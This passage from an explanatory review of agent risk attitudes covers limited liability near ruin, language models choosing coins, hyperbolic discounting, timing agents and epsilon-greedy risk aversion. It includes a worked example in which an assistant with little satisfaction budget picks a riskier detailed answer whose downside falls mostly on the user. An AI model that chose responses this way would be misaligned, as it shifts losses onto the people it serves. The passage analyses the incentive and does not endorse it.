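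Value iteration also uses the exact probabilities, which a learning agent would not have. Chen therefore trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The agents trained for 500,000 episodes and chose actions at random half the time. Q-learning estimates what an action would be worth if the agent chose its best-rated action from then on, so the random choices should not in themselves make the agents look cautious. The learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline, and both zones appeared.

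The correlations are less informative than they look because they compare values rather than choices. When ruin is worth −100,000, estimates can match the overall shape of the value function almost perfectly and still rank two similar actions wrongly. The appearance of the zones is better evidence, but the agents kept a separate estimate for every state, and Chen leaves neural networks to future work.

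### Limited liability

An agent near ruin may also gamble because it will not have to pay the full loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse this with their model of agents that must stop when their budget runs out, which extends *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). In their version, a loss can take the budget to zero but no further:

new budget = old budget + max(−old budget, reward)

If an agent with a budget of 10 faces a loss of 100, it therefore loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this *limited liability*, the term for the rule that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

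One example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied response adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user leaves if the budget runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The last column shows the value of each choice to the assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left.

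| Choice | Possible results | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Both bad results now carry a penalty of 10, so only their probabilities matter. The moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8, and the detailed one is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9, so the assistant picks the detailed answer. If the user bears the whole loss, that choice is 2.5 worse on average than the moderate answer.

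### Budget and time

With more rounds left, ruin also costs the agent all the rewards it could have earned later. The two effects oppose each other, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each is stronger. When the budget is small, an agent with few rounds left chooses the action with the best upside, however bad its downside, while an agent with many rounds left chooses the action most likely to keep it going. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, as if it could not be ruined. In the assistant example, a budget of 100 per remaining round is certainly enough.

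A low-budget assistant with a long conversation ahead therefore begins by asking for more detail, which adds only 1 per round but cannot end the conversation. Once its budget is above 20, it can survive one dissatisfied response, and it eventually moves to the moderate answer. This caution is worthwhile only over a long horizon. In one comparison, the agent stopped taking the risky action once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A 5% risk of ending the conversation loses little expected reward when few rounds remain, but the loss grows with each extra round, while the reward given up to build the budget stays about the same.

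Jarne Ornia and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomly generated problem with ten actions. At short horizons, the agent did better than it would have by always taking the action with the highest average reward and bearing its losses in full. At long horizons it did worse, because it had to give up reward to avoid ruin.

The planning horizon can therefore also produce an unintended tendency. A designer may give an agent a short horizon to save computation while the user cares about the long run. The agent will then take risks that would be a mistake over the user's horizon, even though it is rewarded for the outcomes the user wants.

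### Why a larger penalty can fail

With a budget of 10, penalising the very dissatisfied response more heavily does not discourage the detailed answer, because the agent loses 10 whether the stated penalty is 100 or a million.

Making another action more attractive can work. In the one-round example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral response would make asking for detail worth more than 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such a bonus always exists if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the one the designer wants to prevent. A bonus for satisfied responses would not favour the moderate answer, because the detailed answer produces satisfied responses more often.

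They add that if the assistant could not ask for detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the very dissatisfied response at low budgets. This claim seems too strong. Only the moderate answer can produce a merely dissatisfied response, so raising the reward for that response from −20 to +5 would make the moderate answer worth 9.5. This change would be a poor remedy because it rewards the assistant for disappointing the user, but it shows that their condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

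In Chen's growth environment, any ruin value below about −32 does deter gambling near the boundary. The models score the last step differently. Chen's agent receives the full loss plus the discounted value of ruin, while Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent loses only what it has left. This detail can determine whether an agent near failure should be cautious or reckless, so in a real training environment the investigator should read the code that ends an episode and check what reward the final step gives.

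### Language models near ruin

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also posed a limited-liability problem to five language models. Each model starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game stops if the money runs out. In the prompt, the model is a rational player who wants to maximise expected returns and must choose a coin for the first round.

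With three rounds to play, the gold coin is the better first choice if the player never has to pay the debt, because it leads to an average final sum of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason at length before answering, all chose gold when prompted to compute for as long as they needed, and silver when prompted to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason in this way, chose silver even without being told to answer quickly. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver, which is then the better choice.

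Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they did not aim for statistically significant results, and the models' printed answers give further reasons for caution. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both put the balance after a loss at −$9. If they counted that debt as a real cost, silver was the right answer to the game as they understood it. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the best choice through a faulty calculation. It gave the gold coin an average of 0 in the final round, ignoring the limited liability it had included in the three-round game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer for three rounds refers to a careful calculation but contains only a general argument about building a larger bankroll.

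Newer models playing a more complex game generally became more cautious rather than reckless when they were short of money. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at poker, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most played more cautiously when one player had fewer chips than the others. When the researchers raised the main forced bet from 10 to 200 chips while every player still started with 1,000, five of the six models entered fewer hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, barely changed.

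This is consistent with the coin results, because a short stack in a long session may reward caution, but it doesn't confirm them. Rong and colleagues measured how often models entered hands and how often they raised before the shared cards appeared, and neither measure shows how close the play was to the best policy.

### From "optimal here" to "caused by this"

A calculation of this kind shows that an incentive is enough to make a behaviour optimal, but not that the incentive produced the behaviour in a particular agent. Even when playing safe near ruin is optimal, an agent might do it for an unrelated reason, such as a learning algorithm that drifts towards steady rewards.

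Biologists have encountered this problem with animals. The *energy budget rule* predicts that an animal with enough food should avoid variable food sources, while one that would starve on the average amount should gamble on them. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts that Caraco and colleagues found this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that chose between a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. But *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that the extensive literature testing the rule offers only weak support for it. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* also calls the evidence mixed, though its own rats partly fit the rule, leaving risky patches early when the next patch was close but not when it was far away.

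The theory can also be made to fit opposite behaviours. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* describes two long-standing views of people in poverty, that they avoid risk because they cannot afford a loss and that they take risks because they have little left to lose. A model with a ruin boundary can produce either pattern, depending on the horizon and the penalty for ruin. Someone who sets those two values after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal, so the investigator should take them from the task before looking at the agent's behaviour.

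The size of the incentive matters too. At S = 7 in Chen's growth environment, caution is worth 32 and the gamble 9.5, a difference that a competent learner should detect. The first choice in the three-round coin game is worth less than 40 cents, so a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily choose either coin.

The growth model's most useful prediction is that caution should stop above S = 30, because 30 is the size of the loss. It also predicts that a loss of 20 would move the limit to 20, provided the gamble was still worth taking farther from ruin and ruin was still bad enough to justify caution. A fixed penalty for variance would not limit caution to states near ruin, because the gamble's variance is the same everywhere. Retraining agents without the boundary is a more direct test, but an existing agent can provide some evidence. If it also refuses the gamble at S = 60,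 where a loss would leave it 30 units from ruin, the boundary cannot explain that refusal.

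## Waiting, patience and timing

Suppose a trained agent stands beside a closed door for twelve steps before it does anything. An observer might call it patient, hesitant or well timed, and each description needs different evidence. *Patience* is a preference for a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one. *Delay* means putting off an act, whether or not waiting brings anything better. *Interval timing* means acting after a particular length of time without access to a clock. An impatient agent can still be slow to act, for instance because every movement reduces its reward. An agent that always waits twelve steps may be reacting to the door opening at step twelve rather than keeping track of time.

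### A near reward or a far one

In the corridor that Prasad uses to test patience, a reward of 0.5 lies about three steps from the start and a reward of 1 about nine steps from it. With a discount factor of γ, the near reward is initially worth 0.5γ³ and the far one γ⁹. These values are equal when γ⁶ = 0.5, or γ ≈ 0.89. A risk-neutral agent should take the far reward when γ is higher than this and the near one when it is lower. The table compares this calculation with the choices of Prasad's agents.

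| Discount factor | Value of near reward | Value of far reward | Share choosing near reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The main shift comes between discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, as the calculation predicts. But discounting can't explain why the agents still took the near reward almost half the time at 0.99, where the far one is worth nearly twice as much. An untrained agent moving at random may find a reward three steps away much sooner than one nine steps away, and then keep returning to it. Prasad reports no test of this. An investigator who had seen the agents only at 0.8 would have attributed all of their impatience to discounting.

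### Discounting as a risk of interruption

Fedus and colleagues describe an equivalence between discounting and a constant risk of stopping. To an agent that discounts by a factor of γ per step, a reward r at step t is worth γᵗr. If an agent does not discount, but its episode continues with probability γ at each step, it collects r with probability γᵗ, so the expected value is also γᵗr.

Discounting and the risk of the episode ending also combine. An agent with γ = 0.99 in a corridor where each step has a 10% chance of ending the episode behaves as if its discount factor were 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, which is almost exactly where the choice flips. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the impatience comes from the designer's discount factor or from the risk in the corridor.

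The equivalence holds only if the risk is constant, the agent cannot influence it, and stopping carries no penalty. The risk of ruin in Chen's model does not meet these conditions, because the agent can avoid it by playing safe. A time limit does not meet them either. If the limit is eight steps, the far reward is out of reach, so the agent should take the near one however high its discount factor is.

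The risk may also differ between episodes without the agent knowing its level. Suppose half of all corridors are safe, and in the rest each step has a 50% chance of ending the episode. The average risk on the first step is then 25%. An agent that survives this step is more likely to be in a safe corridor, so the risk falls to about 17% on the second step and 10% on the third.

In 1998 Sozou worked out a smooth version of this argument, which Fedus and colleagues adapt to reinforcement learning. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time, so that the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent does not know λ, but knows that it follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible values of λ gives

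S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, and many experiments have found a similar pattern in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference when both rewards move further away. With k = 0.5, the near reward in the corridor is worth 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 and the far one 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18, so the agent takes the near one. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.5/7.5 ≈ 0.07 and 1/10.5 ≈ 0.10, so the agent takes the far one. A constant γ never produces this reversal, because the extra ten steps multiply both values by γ¹⁰.

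What the agent does after walking those ten steps depends on its design. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat survival as evidence that the risk is low. In the example, the expected hazard after t steps is k/(1 + kt), so it falls from 0.5 to about 0.08 over the ten steps. An agent that updates its estimate of the hazard in this way still prefers the far reward after the ten steps, whereas an agent that restarts the discount 1/(1 + kt) at each step switches to the near one. Schultheis and colleagues point out that the method of Fedus and colleagues keeps one fixed policy, so it cannot capture preferences that change over time. An observer could tell an agent that updates from one that restarts by offering the same choice, between a reward three steps away and one nine steps away, early and late in an episode.

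A single choice often reveals less about how an agent discounts than its value estimates do. Fedus and colleagues built an environment with several paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. They trained agents without any danger, then tested them with an unknown risk in each episode. When the hyperbolic agent's assumption about the risk was correct, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a constant discount factor γ. But an agent with γ = 0.975 also picked the best path.

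A better score can also suggest the wrong cause. The hyperbolic agent beat a standard one in 14 of 19 Atari games, but another agent did about equally well by learning values at many discount factors and acting on only one. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning the extra values, not from hyperbolic discounting.

### When waiting pays

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare rules for waiting in biology, psychology, economics and machine learning. They find the same rule in each field, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and act when the two rates are equal. In the corridor, the reward doubles over six extra steps, or about 12% per step. At γ = 0.9, each step multiplies the discounted reward by 1.12 × 0.9, which is just over 1, so continuing is barely worthwhile. If a reward instead starts at zero and grows by a fixed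 amount at each step, the best time to collect it is after about 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and about 100 at γ = 0.99.

Slower growth in the reward looks the same as steeper discounting. If the designer cuts the far reward from 1 to 0.8, the discount factor above which the agent waits for it rises from about 0.89 to 0.92. An agent with γ = 0.9 then switches to the near reward and looks less patient, although its discount factor has not changed. A programmed aversion to risk can have a similar effect when the reward grows unpredictably, because the agent counts the uncertainty against waiting.

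Impatience can also look like caution. Tannira and Bettencourt describe a choice between a safe lever and an unknown one that gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, so one pull reveals which. Suppose the safe lever gives 0.6 and the unknown lever has a 30% chance of being the good kind. Trying the unknown lever once gives 0.3 less on average than pulling the safe one, but it also brings a 30% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 on every later pull, an average of 0.12 per pull. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later gains are worth 1.08 in total, so the agent should try the unknown lever. At γ = 0.5 they are worth only 0.12, so the agent should stay with the safe lever, and an observer could easily think it was risk-averse.

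The rule assumes the agent knows how the reward will grow. A learning agent has to discover this by waiting, and one that always collects early may never find out.

### Putting off a decision

An agent may also delay when no reward is growing. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) studied pairs of agents that start at equal distances from a high reward and a low one. Each agent collects a reward if they go to different ones, but neither gets anything if they arrive at the same one together. The pair plays repeatedly, and the fair outcome is to take turns at the high reward. In one version, each agent commits to a direction at the start, while in the other it can change direction until one of them reaches a reward.

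Agents in the second version learned to put off the decision by switching direction endlessly. Episodes became so long that Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla had to set a step limit. They gave timed-out episodes a reward of 0 and wrote that they were unsure of the consequences. The agents were already delaying before there was a limit, so the zero reward did not cause the delaying, but it may have sustained it. A collision also gives 0, so when two agents head for the same reward, each loses nothing by stalling instead of colliding, and the other might still give way. A penalty for timing out would remove that advantage, but the paper does not report trying one.

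The discount factor may matter too. A ten-step delay removes about 65% of a reward's value at γ = 0.9 but only about 10% at 0.99, so a more patient agent has less reason to decide quickly. When Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla raised the discount factor to 0.99 in the second version, turn-taking disappeared completely. However, they describe their results for agents with unmodified rewards as inconclusive.

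The researchers did not see the endless switching once they programmed the agents with a form of loss aversion. This reduced an agent's reward by a fraction of the amount by which its recent earnings trailed the other agent's. "Loss" here means falling behind a partner, whereas in prospect theory it means a person's own losses. When the fraction was one half, the agents began taking turns sooner in both versions. Two agents that keep timing out earn the same, so the penalty does not apply to them. The change must have discouraged stalling indirectly, perhaps by making it less rewarding to accept the low reward every time, but the researchers do not explain how.

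### Time limits and step costs

Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step to make it hurry, but whether it then waits or takes a risk can depend on the time limit. Suppose an attempt to reach a goal takes ten steps and has a 40% chance of earning 1 and a 60% chance of a crash that loses 1. Ignoring discounting, the attempt averages −0.2, so an agent that can wait without penalty should let the time run out. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the attempt averages −0.3. Waiting out a limit of 20 steps gives −0.2, which is still better, but waiting out a limit of 100 steps gives −1, so the agent should make the attempt immediately.

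A penalty on movement alone has the opposite effect, because standing still is not penalised. At 0.1 per forward step, standing still may well have been the best policy for Prasad's "depressed" agents, but they also stopped at much lower penalties. In one lava world, a penalty of 0.01 reduced the share of forward moves from 0.81 to 0.01. In another it made almost no difference, but a penalty of 0.02 stopped the agents there too. Even at 0.02, the penalties for a 20-step walk would total only 0.4, well below the reward for reaching the goal, so the agents were giving up reward by standing still. This is probably because an untrained agent is penalised for every forward step long before it first reaches the goal, so it learns to avoid moving before it learns that moving can lead to the reward.

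Agents can stay in one place even without a step cost. Under common default settings for the learning algorithm, Prasad's agents in a world of moving obstacles turned on the spot until time ran out. He reports that raising the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions solved the problem, although his results table shows that agents with these changes had a success rate of only 30% in that world.

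### Keeping track of an interval

Researchers usually study interval timing by rewarding it, so an agent's accuracy needs no special explanation. But the reward does not specify how the agent keeps time or what errors it makes.

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to reproduce the interval between two flashes on a screen. The second flash comes 10 to 100 frames after the first. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval. Some agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next, while others had feedforward networks, which receive only the current frame.

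The recurrent agents were almost perfectly accurate, even on intervals they had not met in training. Activity in their memory units rose between the flashes and fell afterwards, like a counter. The feedforward agents had no internal record of when the flash came, but they also learned the task, more slowly and less precisely. After the first flash, they moved their gaze along a fixed path, so the position of their gaze showed how much time had passed. The reward did not depend on this path, and an observer might have dismissed it as a restless habit, but penalising the movement would probably have ruined the agents' timing.

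The feedforward agents also made the longest intervals too short and the shortest too long, and their responses varied more as the interval grew. Humans and monkeys do the same. Deverett and colleagues fitted a model in which the agent measures time imprecisely and corrects for the range of intervals it has met. No interval exceeded 100 frames, so a measurement of 100 is more likely to be too high than too low, and a lower answer is the better guess. On this account, leaning towards the middle helps an imprecise agent earn reward. If that is right, agents trained on intervals of 50 to 140 frames should lean towards 95 instead of 55. The model fits only approximately, and Deverett and colleagues warn that several versions of it could fit equally well.

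The growing spread is harder to attribute to the reward. The reward formula included a term that could allow larger errors on longer intervals, but the researchers usually set it to zero. The recurrent agents had narrower spreads under the same reward, so the feedforward agents' way of keeping time is a more likely cause.

Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. The reward was +1 for each correct mark and −1 for each wrong or missed one. The agent's memory units oscillated with a period of four frames, and those with the most influence on the marking action oscillated strongly. The agent also kept time on other videos, including a blank one, so its timing did not depend on the pictures.

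The task left few alternatives to oscillation, although the reward did not require it. A blank video never changes, so a network that marks every fourth frame has to repeat some internal cycle. The agents that Deverett and colleagues trained had to measure a new interval on each trial, and a counter is more useful for that. The timing method therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the network.

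### Timing that earns nothing extra

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez et al., 2026) tested whether agents keep time when accuracy earns no reward. The agent puts an onion in an oven, collects the soup when it is ready and delivers it for a reward of 1. Cooking takes a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24 depending on the version, and the agent gets no signal of how long the soup has been cooking. Discounting gives the agent a reason not to collect the soup late, but trying to take it early has no effect, so the agent loses nothing by trying at every step.

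Agents without memory checked almost from the start. Recurrent agents with at least 125 memory units generally waited longer, and the delay grew with the cooking time. Both policies receive the same reward, so the choice between them resembles that of the agent that always pulls lever A when the two levers are equally good. A small penalty for each early check would break the tie and give agents a reason to time their checks.

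However, the measure behind this finding records only when the agent began its last unbroken run of checks, so an agent can appear to know the cooking time without having estimated it. If the soup needs 12 steps and an agent checks on every second step, its earlier checks do not count, because it broke them off, and it scores 12. Pednekar and colleagues also treat varied movements during the wait as a sign of internal timekeeping, but an agent wandering aimlessly would show the same variety. Doubling the cooking time after training would be a better test, because an agent that had learned the interval should start checking at the old time.

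In a second version of the kitchen, collecting the soup too early or too late reduced the reward. When the reward required collecting the soup at the exact step, agents with a standard memory network could learn to do so, but agents with a network modelled more closely on biological neurons could not. When the reward allowed some leeway, 83% of runs with the second network mastered five different cooking times, compared with 42% with the standard one.

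A third version has two delivery counters, one for soup that cooked for a short time and one for soup that cooked for a long time. Pednekar and colleagues tested agents on times in between, for which training had set no correct answer. Recurrent agents with enough memory switched gradually from "short" to "long", as people do. The agents' switching points followed the geometric mean of the short and long times, while people's follow the arithmetic mean more closely, so the agents treated more times as long. For cooking times of 2 and 32 steps, the geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 32) is 8 and the arithmetic mean is 17. Pednekar and colleagues report no quantitative evidence of human-like timing, though their human data came from other experiments.

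### Separating the causes

An investigator can predict how each suspected cause of impatience should affect choices in the corridor. With γ = 0.95 and no risk, time limit or step cost, the near reward is worth 0.43 and the far one 0.63, so the agent should choose the far one. Each row of the table changes one setting, and every change makes the near reward the better choice. The last two columns show the best choice if the investigator then either moves both rewards ten steps further away or doubles their size.

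| Change | Near | Far | Both ten steps further | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower γ to 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.23 | Near | Near |
| Add a 10% risk of ending at each step | 0.31 | 0.24 | Near | Near |
| Set a time limit of 8 steps | 0.43 | 0 | Neither is in reach | Near |
| Charge 0.05 per forward step | 0.29 | 0.26 | Neither is worth the walk | Far |

Doubling the rewards reveals a step cost, because the cost stays the same while the rewards grow. Moving the rewards farther away reveals a time limit, and can also reveal a risk of unknown size, because the agent may then switch to the far reward. A lower discount factor and a constant risk lead to the same choices in every column, so to separate them the investigator has to train new agents with one changed and the other fixed.

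These predictions describe agents that have learned the task perfectly. Prasad's agents often took the near reward even at γ = 0.99, so the right comparison is with agents actually trained in the neutral setting. Those should be new agents rather than old ones retrained with a different setting. Prasad took five agents trained with steep discounting, restored the discount factor to 0.99 and continued their training. None ever chose the far reward, although agents trained at 0.99 from the beginning chose it about half the time. He suggests that the old policy still earned enough reward that the agents never went far enough to discover the better one.

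## Checking whether the learning algorithm is the cause

Discounting cannot explain why Prasad's agents so often took the near reward at a discount factor of 0.99, so the learning algorithm may be the cause. An investigator can check this by changing the learner and keeping the task the same. For example, Prasad's agents could explore more at the start of training, which would help them find the far reward sooner. If they then preferred the far reward, the task alone could not have produced the impatience.

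If the tendency survives the change, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the task or something both learners share. Changing only the suspected component is therefore better than replacing the whole algorithm. The new learner must also have mastered the task, because a learner that chooses at random would appear to have lost the tendency.

### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what has worked will neglect options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe this pattern in people and organisations. They call it the *hot stove effect*, because a cat that burns itself on a hot stove may avoid all stoves afterwards and never discover that most of them are cold. They show that learning from success can produce the pattern without a cautious character or culture,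 which observers often assume is the cause.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that the effect arises because learners keep choosing options they overestimate, and so discover the mistake, but avoid options they underestimate and get no new evidence about them. Denrell extends the theory to learners that choose an unpromising option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

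Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. But such a learner also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) used reinforcement learning to explain why bumblebees avoid risk. In earlier experiments by Real, every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 and the rest held none. Both colours averaged 2, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue. One explanation is that each extra drop of nectar is worth less to a bee than the last. An earlier computer model had assumed this, but Niv and colleagues left the assumption out of theirs.

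Each simulated bee made 100 landings in a field of blue and yellow flowers. A small neural network controlled the bee's flight, and a learning rule adjusted the network's connections. The bee's "genes" set both the initial network and the learning rule, and bees that collected more nectar were more likely to have offspring. The two colours swapped nectar levels partway through each bee's life, so a fixed preference for one colour was little use. After 500 generations, bees in five of ten runs had evolved the ability to learn which colour was better.

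When Niv and colleagues tested the evolved bees in a new environment, the bees avoided risk. Evolution could have favoured this directly, because the steady flower in the original environment was also the richer one, with 0.7 microlitres of nectar against an average of 0.2 for the variable one. However, risk aversion also emerged in bees that evolved in an environment with no risk. Niv and colleagues also prove mathematically that risk aversion follows from the learning itself.

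A simplified example shows how fast learning can have this effect. Suppose a bee judges each colour only by the last flower of that colour it visited. It leaves yellow after the first empty flower, so it visits 1.5 yellow flowers in a row on average. If each later visit has a 10% chance of being to yellow, the bee makes nine visits to blue on average before it returns, so about 86% of its visits are to blue. The 10% is arbitrary. The bee is cautious even though it has no dislike of variation.

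### A few pulls by hand

The ε-greedy algorithm has the same weakness. Suppose it chooses between the two original levers, where A always gives a reward of 0 and B gives +1 or −1. The ε is the probability that it picks a lever at random to explore. The table shows how five pulls might go.

| Pull | Lever | Payout | B's average | Lever with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | +1 | 1 | B |
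| 2 | B | −1 | 0 | Tie |
| 3 | B | −1 | −0.33 | A |
| 4 | A | 0 | −0.33 | A |
| 5 | A | 0 | −0.33 | A |

After the first pull the agent overestimates B, but it pulls B again and the error disappears. After the third pull it underestimates B, and this error can last much longer. Pulling A provides no information about B, so B's average changes only when the agent explores. With ε = 0.1, the agent explores on one pull in ten and picks B half of those times, so it tries B about once in 20 pulls. Each such pull has a 50% chance of a loss, and another loss would lower B's average to −0.5.

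Because A's average is always 0, the agent's preference depends only on whether the total of B's payouts is above or below zero. Haupt and Narayanan treat this total as a random walk. Each pull of B is equally likely to move the total up or down, but the agent pulls B 95% of the time when the total is above zero and only 5% of the time when it is below. The total therefore changes more slowly below zero and spends most of its time there, so the agent usually prefers A.

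In the long run, the chance that such a walk is on a given side of zero is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its movement per pull on that side. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is √0.95, or about 0.97, above zero and √0.05, or about 0.22, below. B therefore has the higher average about 19% of the time (0.22/(0.22 + 0.97)). At ε = 0.01 this falls to about 7%, so an agent that explores less is more biased against B.

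### The theorem and the simulations

In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) call an algorithm *perfectly risk-averse* if its probability of choosing the least risky of the options tied for best approaches one. They prove that ε-greedy is perfectly risk-averse when one of the best options has a fixed payout and the other options have continuous payouts spread symmetrically around their averages. The proof also works for an option that pays +1 or −1.

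The theorem has two conditions on exploration. First, ε must shrink towards zero, so that the agent wastes a smaller and smaller share of its pulls. Second, the sum of ε over all pulls must be infinite, so that the agent never stops exploring. Setting ε to 1/t on pull t meets both conditions. An agent with this schedule explores about 7.5 times in its first 1,000 pulls and about seven more times in the next 999,000. Only about half of those explorations are pulls of B, so an agent that has been unlucky with B could take a very long time to correct its low estimate of B.

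The proof is based on how long the total has stayed on one side of zero, which tends to grow without limit. If the total has been above zero, the agent has pulled B almost every time, and each pull could have brought it back down. For continuous, symmetric payouts, the chance that a random walk stays above zero for n steps is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.6% for 10,000. When the total is below zero, it changes so rarely that it can easily stay there.

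Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, with 100 runs each, suggest that the result holds more widely. With ε = 1/t, agents quickly settled on a safe lever paying 0 rather than risky ones with payouts spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1. When every competitive lever was risky, agents still favoured the least risky one, but not exclusively. A test with an asymmetric payout is harder to assess because the paper describes a sure 10 against an exponential distribution with a rate of 10, which would average 0.1 and make the safe lever far better. The researchers presumably meant an average of 10.

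In the most important simulation, the risky lever was the better choice. Its rewards ranged from −1 to 1.2 and averaged 0.1, while the safe lever gave 0. After 1,000 pulls, agents still chose the safe lever more than half the time, giving up an average of 0.1 with each choice. An agent given the averages would always choose the risky lever. The agents' caution therefore cannot be a way of earning more reward, as caution can be when an agent is close to ruin.

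Haupt and Narayanan suggest that a lender's algorithm could reject applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants would repay just as often on average. A lender doesn't learn whether someone it rejects would have repaid, just as the agent learns nothing about lever B by pulling lever A. However, the researchers' evidence comes from an agent choosing between levers, and they do not test the algorithm on lending data.

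### Repairing the algorithm

If the aversion arises because the total moves too slowly below zero, making it move faster there should remove the aversion. Haupt and Narayanan's first repair divides each payout by √p, where p is the probability of the agent choosing that lever at the time. With ε = 0.1, this multiplies a payout from B by about 4.5 if the agent was favouring A, and barely changes it if the agent was favouring B. Below zero, the total still moves rarely, but in bigger jumps.

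They also tried dividing by p itself, which is the standard way to make the estimate correct on average. The table gives the long-run calculation for each version at a fixed ε of 0.1 and the result of the simulations, in which exploration shrank over time.

| Payout divided by | Movement per pull above zero | Movement per pull below zero | Time that B leads | Agents in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
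| 1 (no change) | 0.97 | 0.22 | 19% | Risk-averse |
| √p | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | Risk-neutral |
| p | 1.03 | 4.47 | 81% | Risk-seeking |

This is better evidence than replacing ε-greedy with an unrelated algorithm, which would change many things at once and so show only that something about ε-greedy mattered. Here the levers, the reward and the exploration rule can all stay the same, and only the weight on each payout changes. The last row also rules out the simpler explanation that the agent avoids B only because its estimates are too low on average. If so, correcting the average would have made the agent neutral, but it became risk-seeking. An estimate can be right on average and still be above zero most of the time, and the agent responds only to which lever has the higher estimate.

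The square-root repair does not always work. Haupt and Narayanan prove that it works for two levers that both average 0, one of them with a fixed payout, if the exploration rate ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In simulation, it worked with ε = t^(−0.49), but with ε = 1/t agents still favoured the fixed-payout lever. This is probably because the slower schedule gives about 65 explorations in the first 1,000 pulls instead of 7.5, so the reweighting has more payouts to act on. The repair also failed when the researchers added a third lever that always paid −1.

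Their second repair gives each lever a bonus for having been tried less often. The agent compares

average payout + ρ√(log t / N)

where N is the number of times it has pulled the lever and ρ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after 1,000 pulls the agent has tried B only four times, with an average of −0.5. With ρ = 2, B's bonus is about 2.6, which raises its score to 2.1. A's bonus is less than 0.2, so the agent tries B again. This directly addresses the lack of new evidence, and Haupt and Narayanan prove that it restores neutrality for any number of levers if ρ is large enough.

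With ρ = 2, the paper reports neutral behaviour in two simulations, although its caption describes a preference for the safer lever in both graphs. With ρ = 0.02, B's bonus in the example would be only about 0.03, and agents in the simulation were risk-averse again. If a lack of evidence about B causes the aversion, a bonus too small to make the agent try B should have little effect.

### Learning more from good news

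An algorithm can also produce a tendency by treating good and bad results differently. Suppose an agent expects a payout of v and receives x. It might update its estimate with one learning rate, α₊, after a pleasant surprise, and another, α₋, after an unpleasant one:

v ← v + α₊(x − v) if x is above v

v ← v + α₋(x − v) if x is below v

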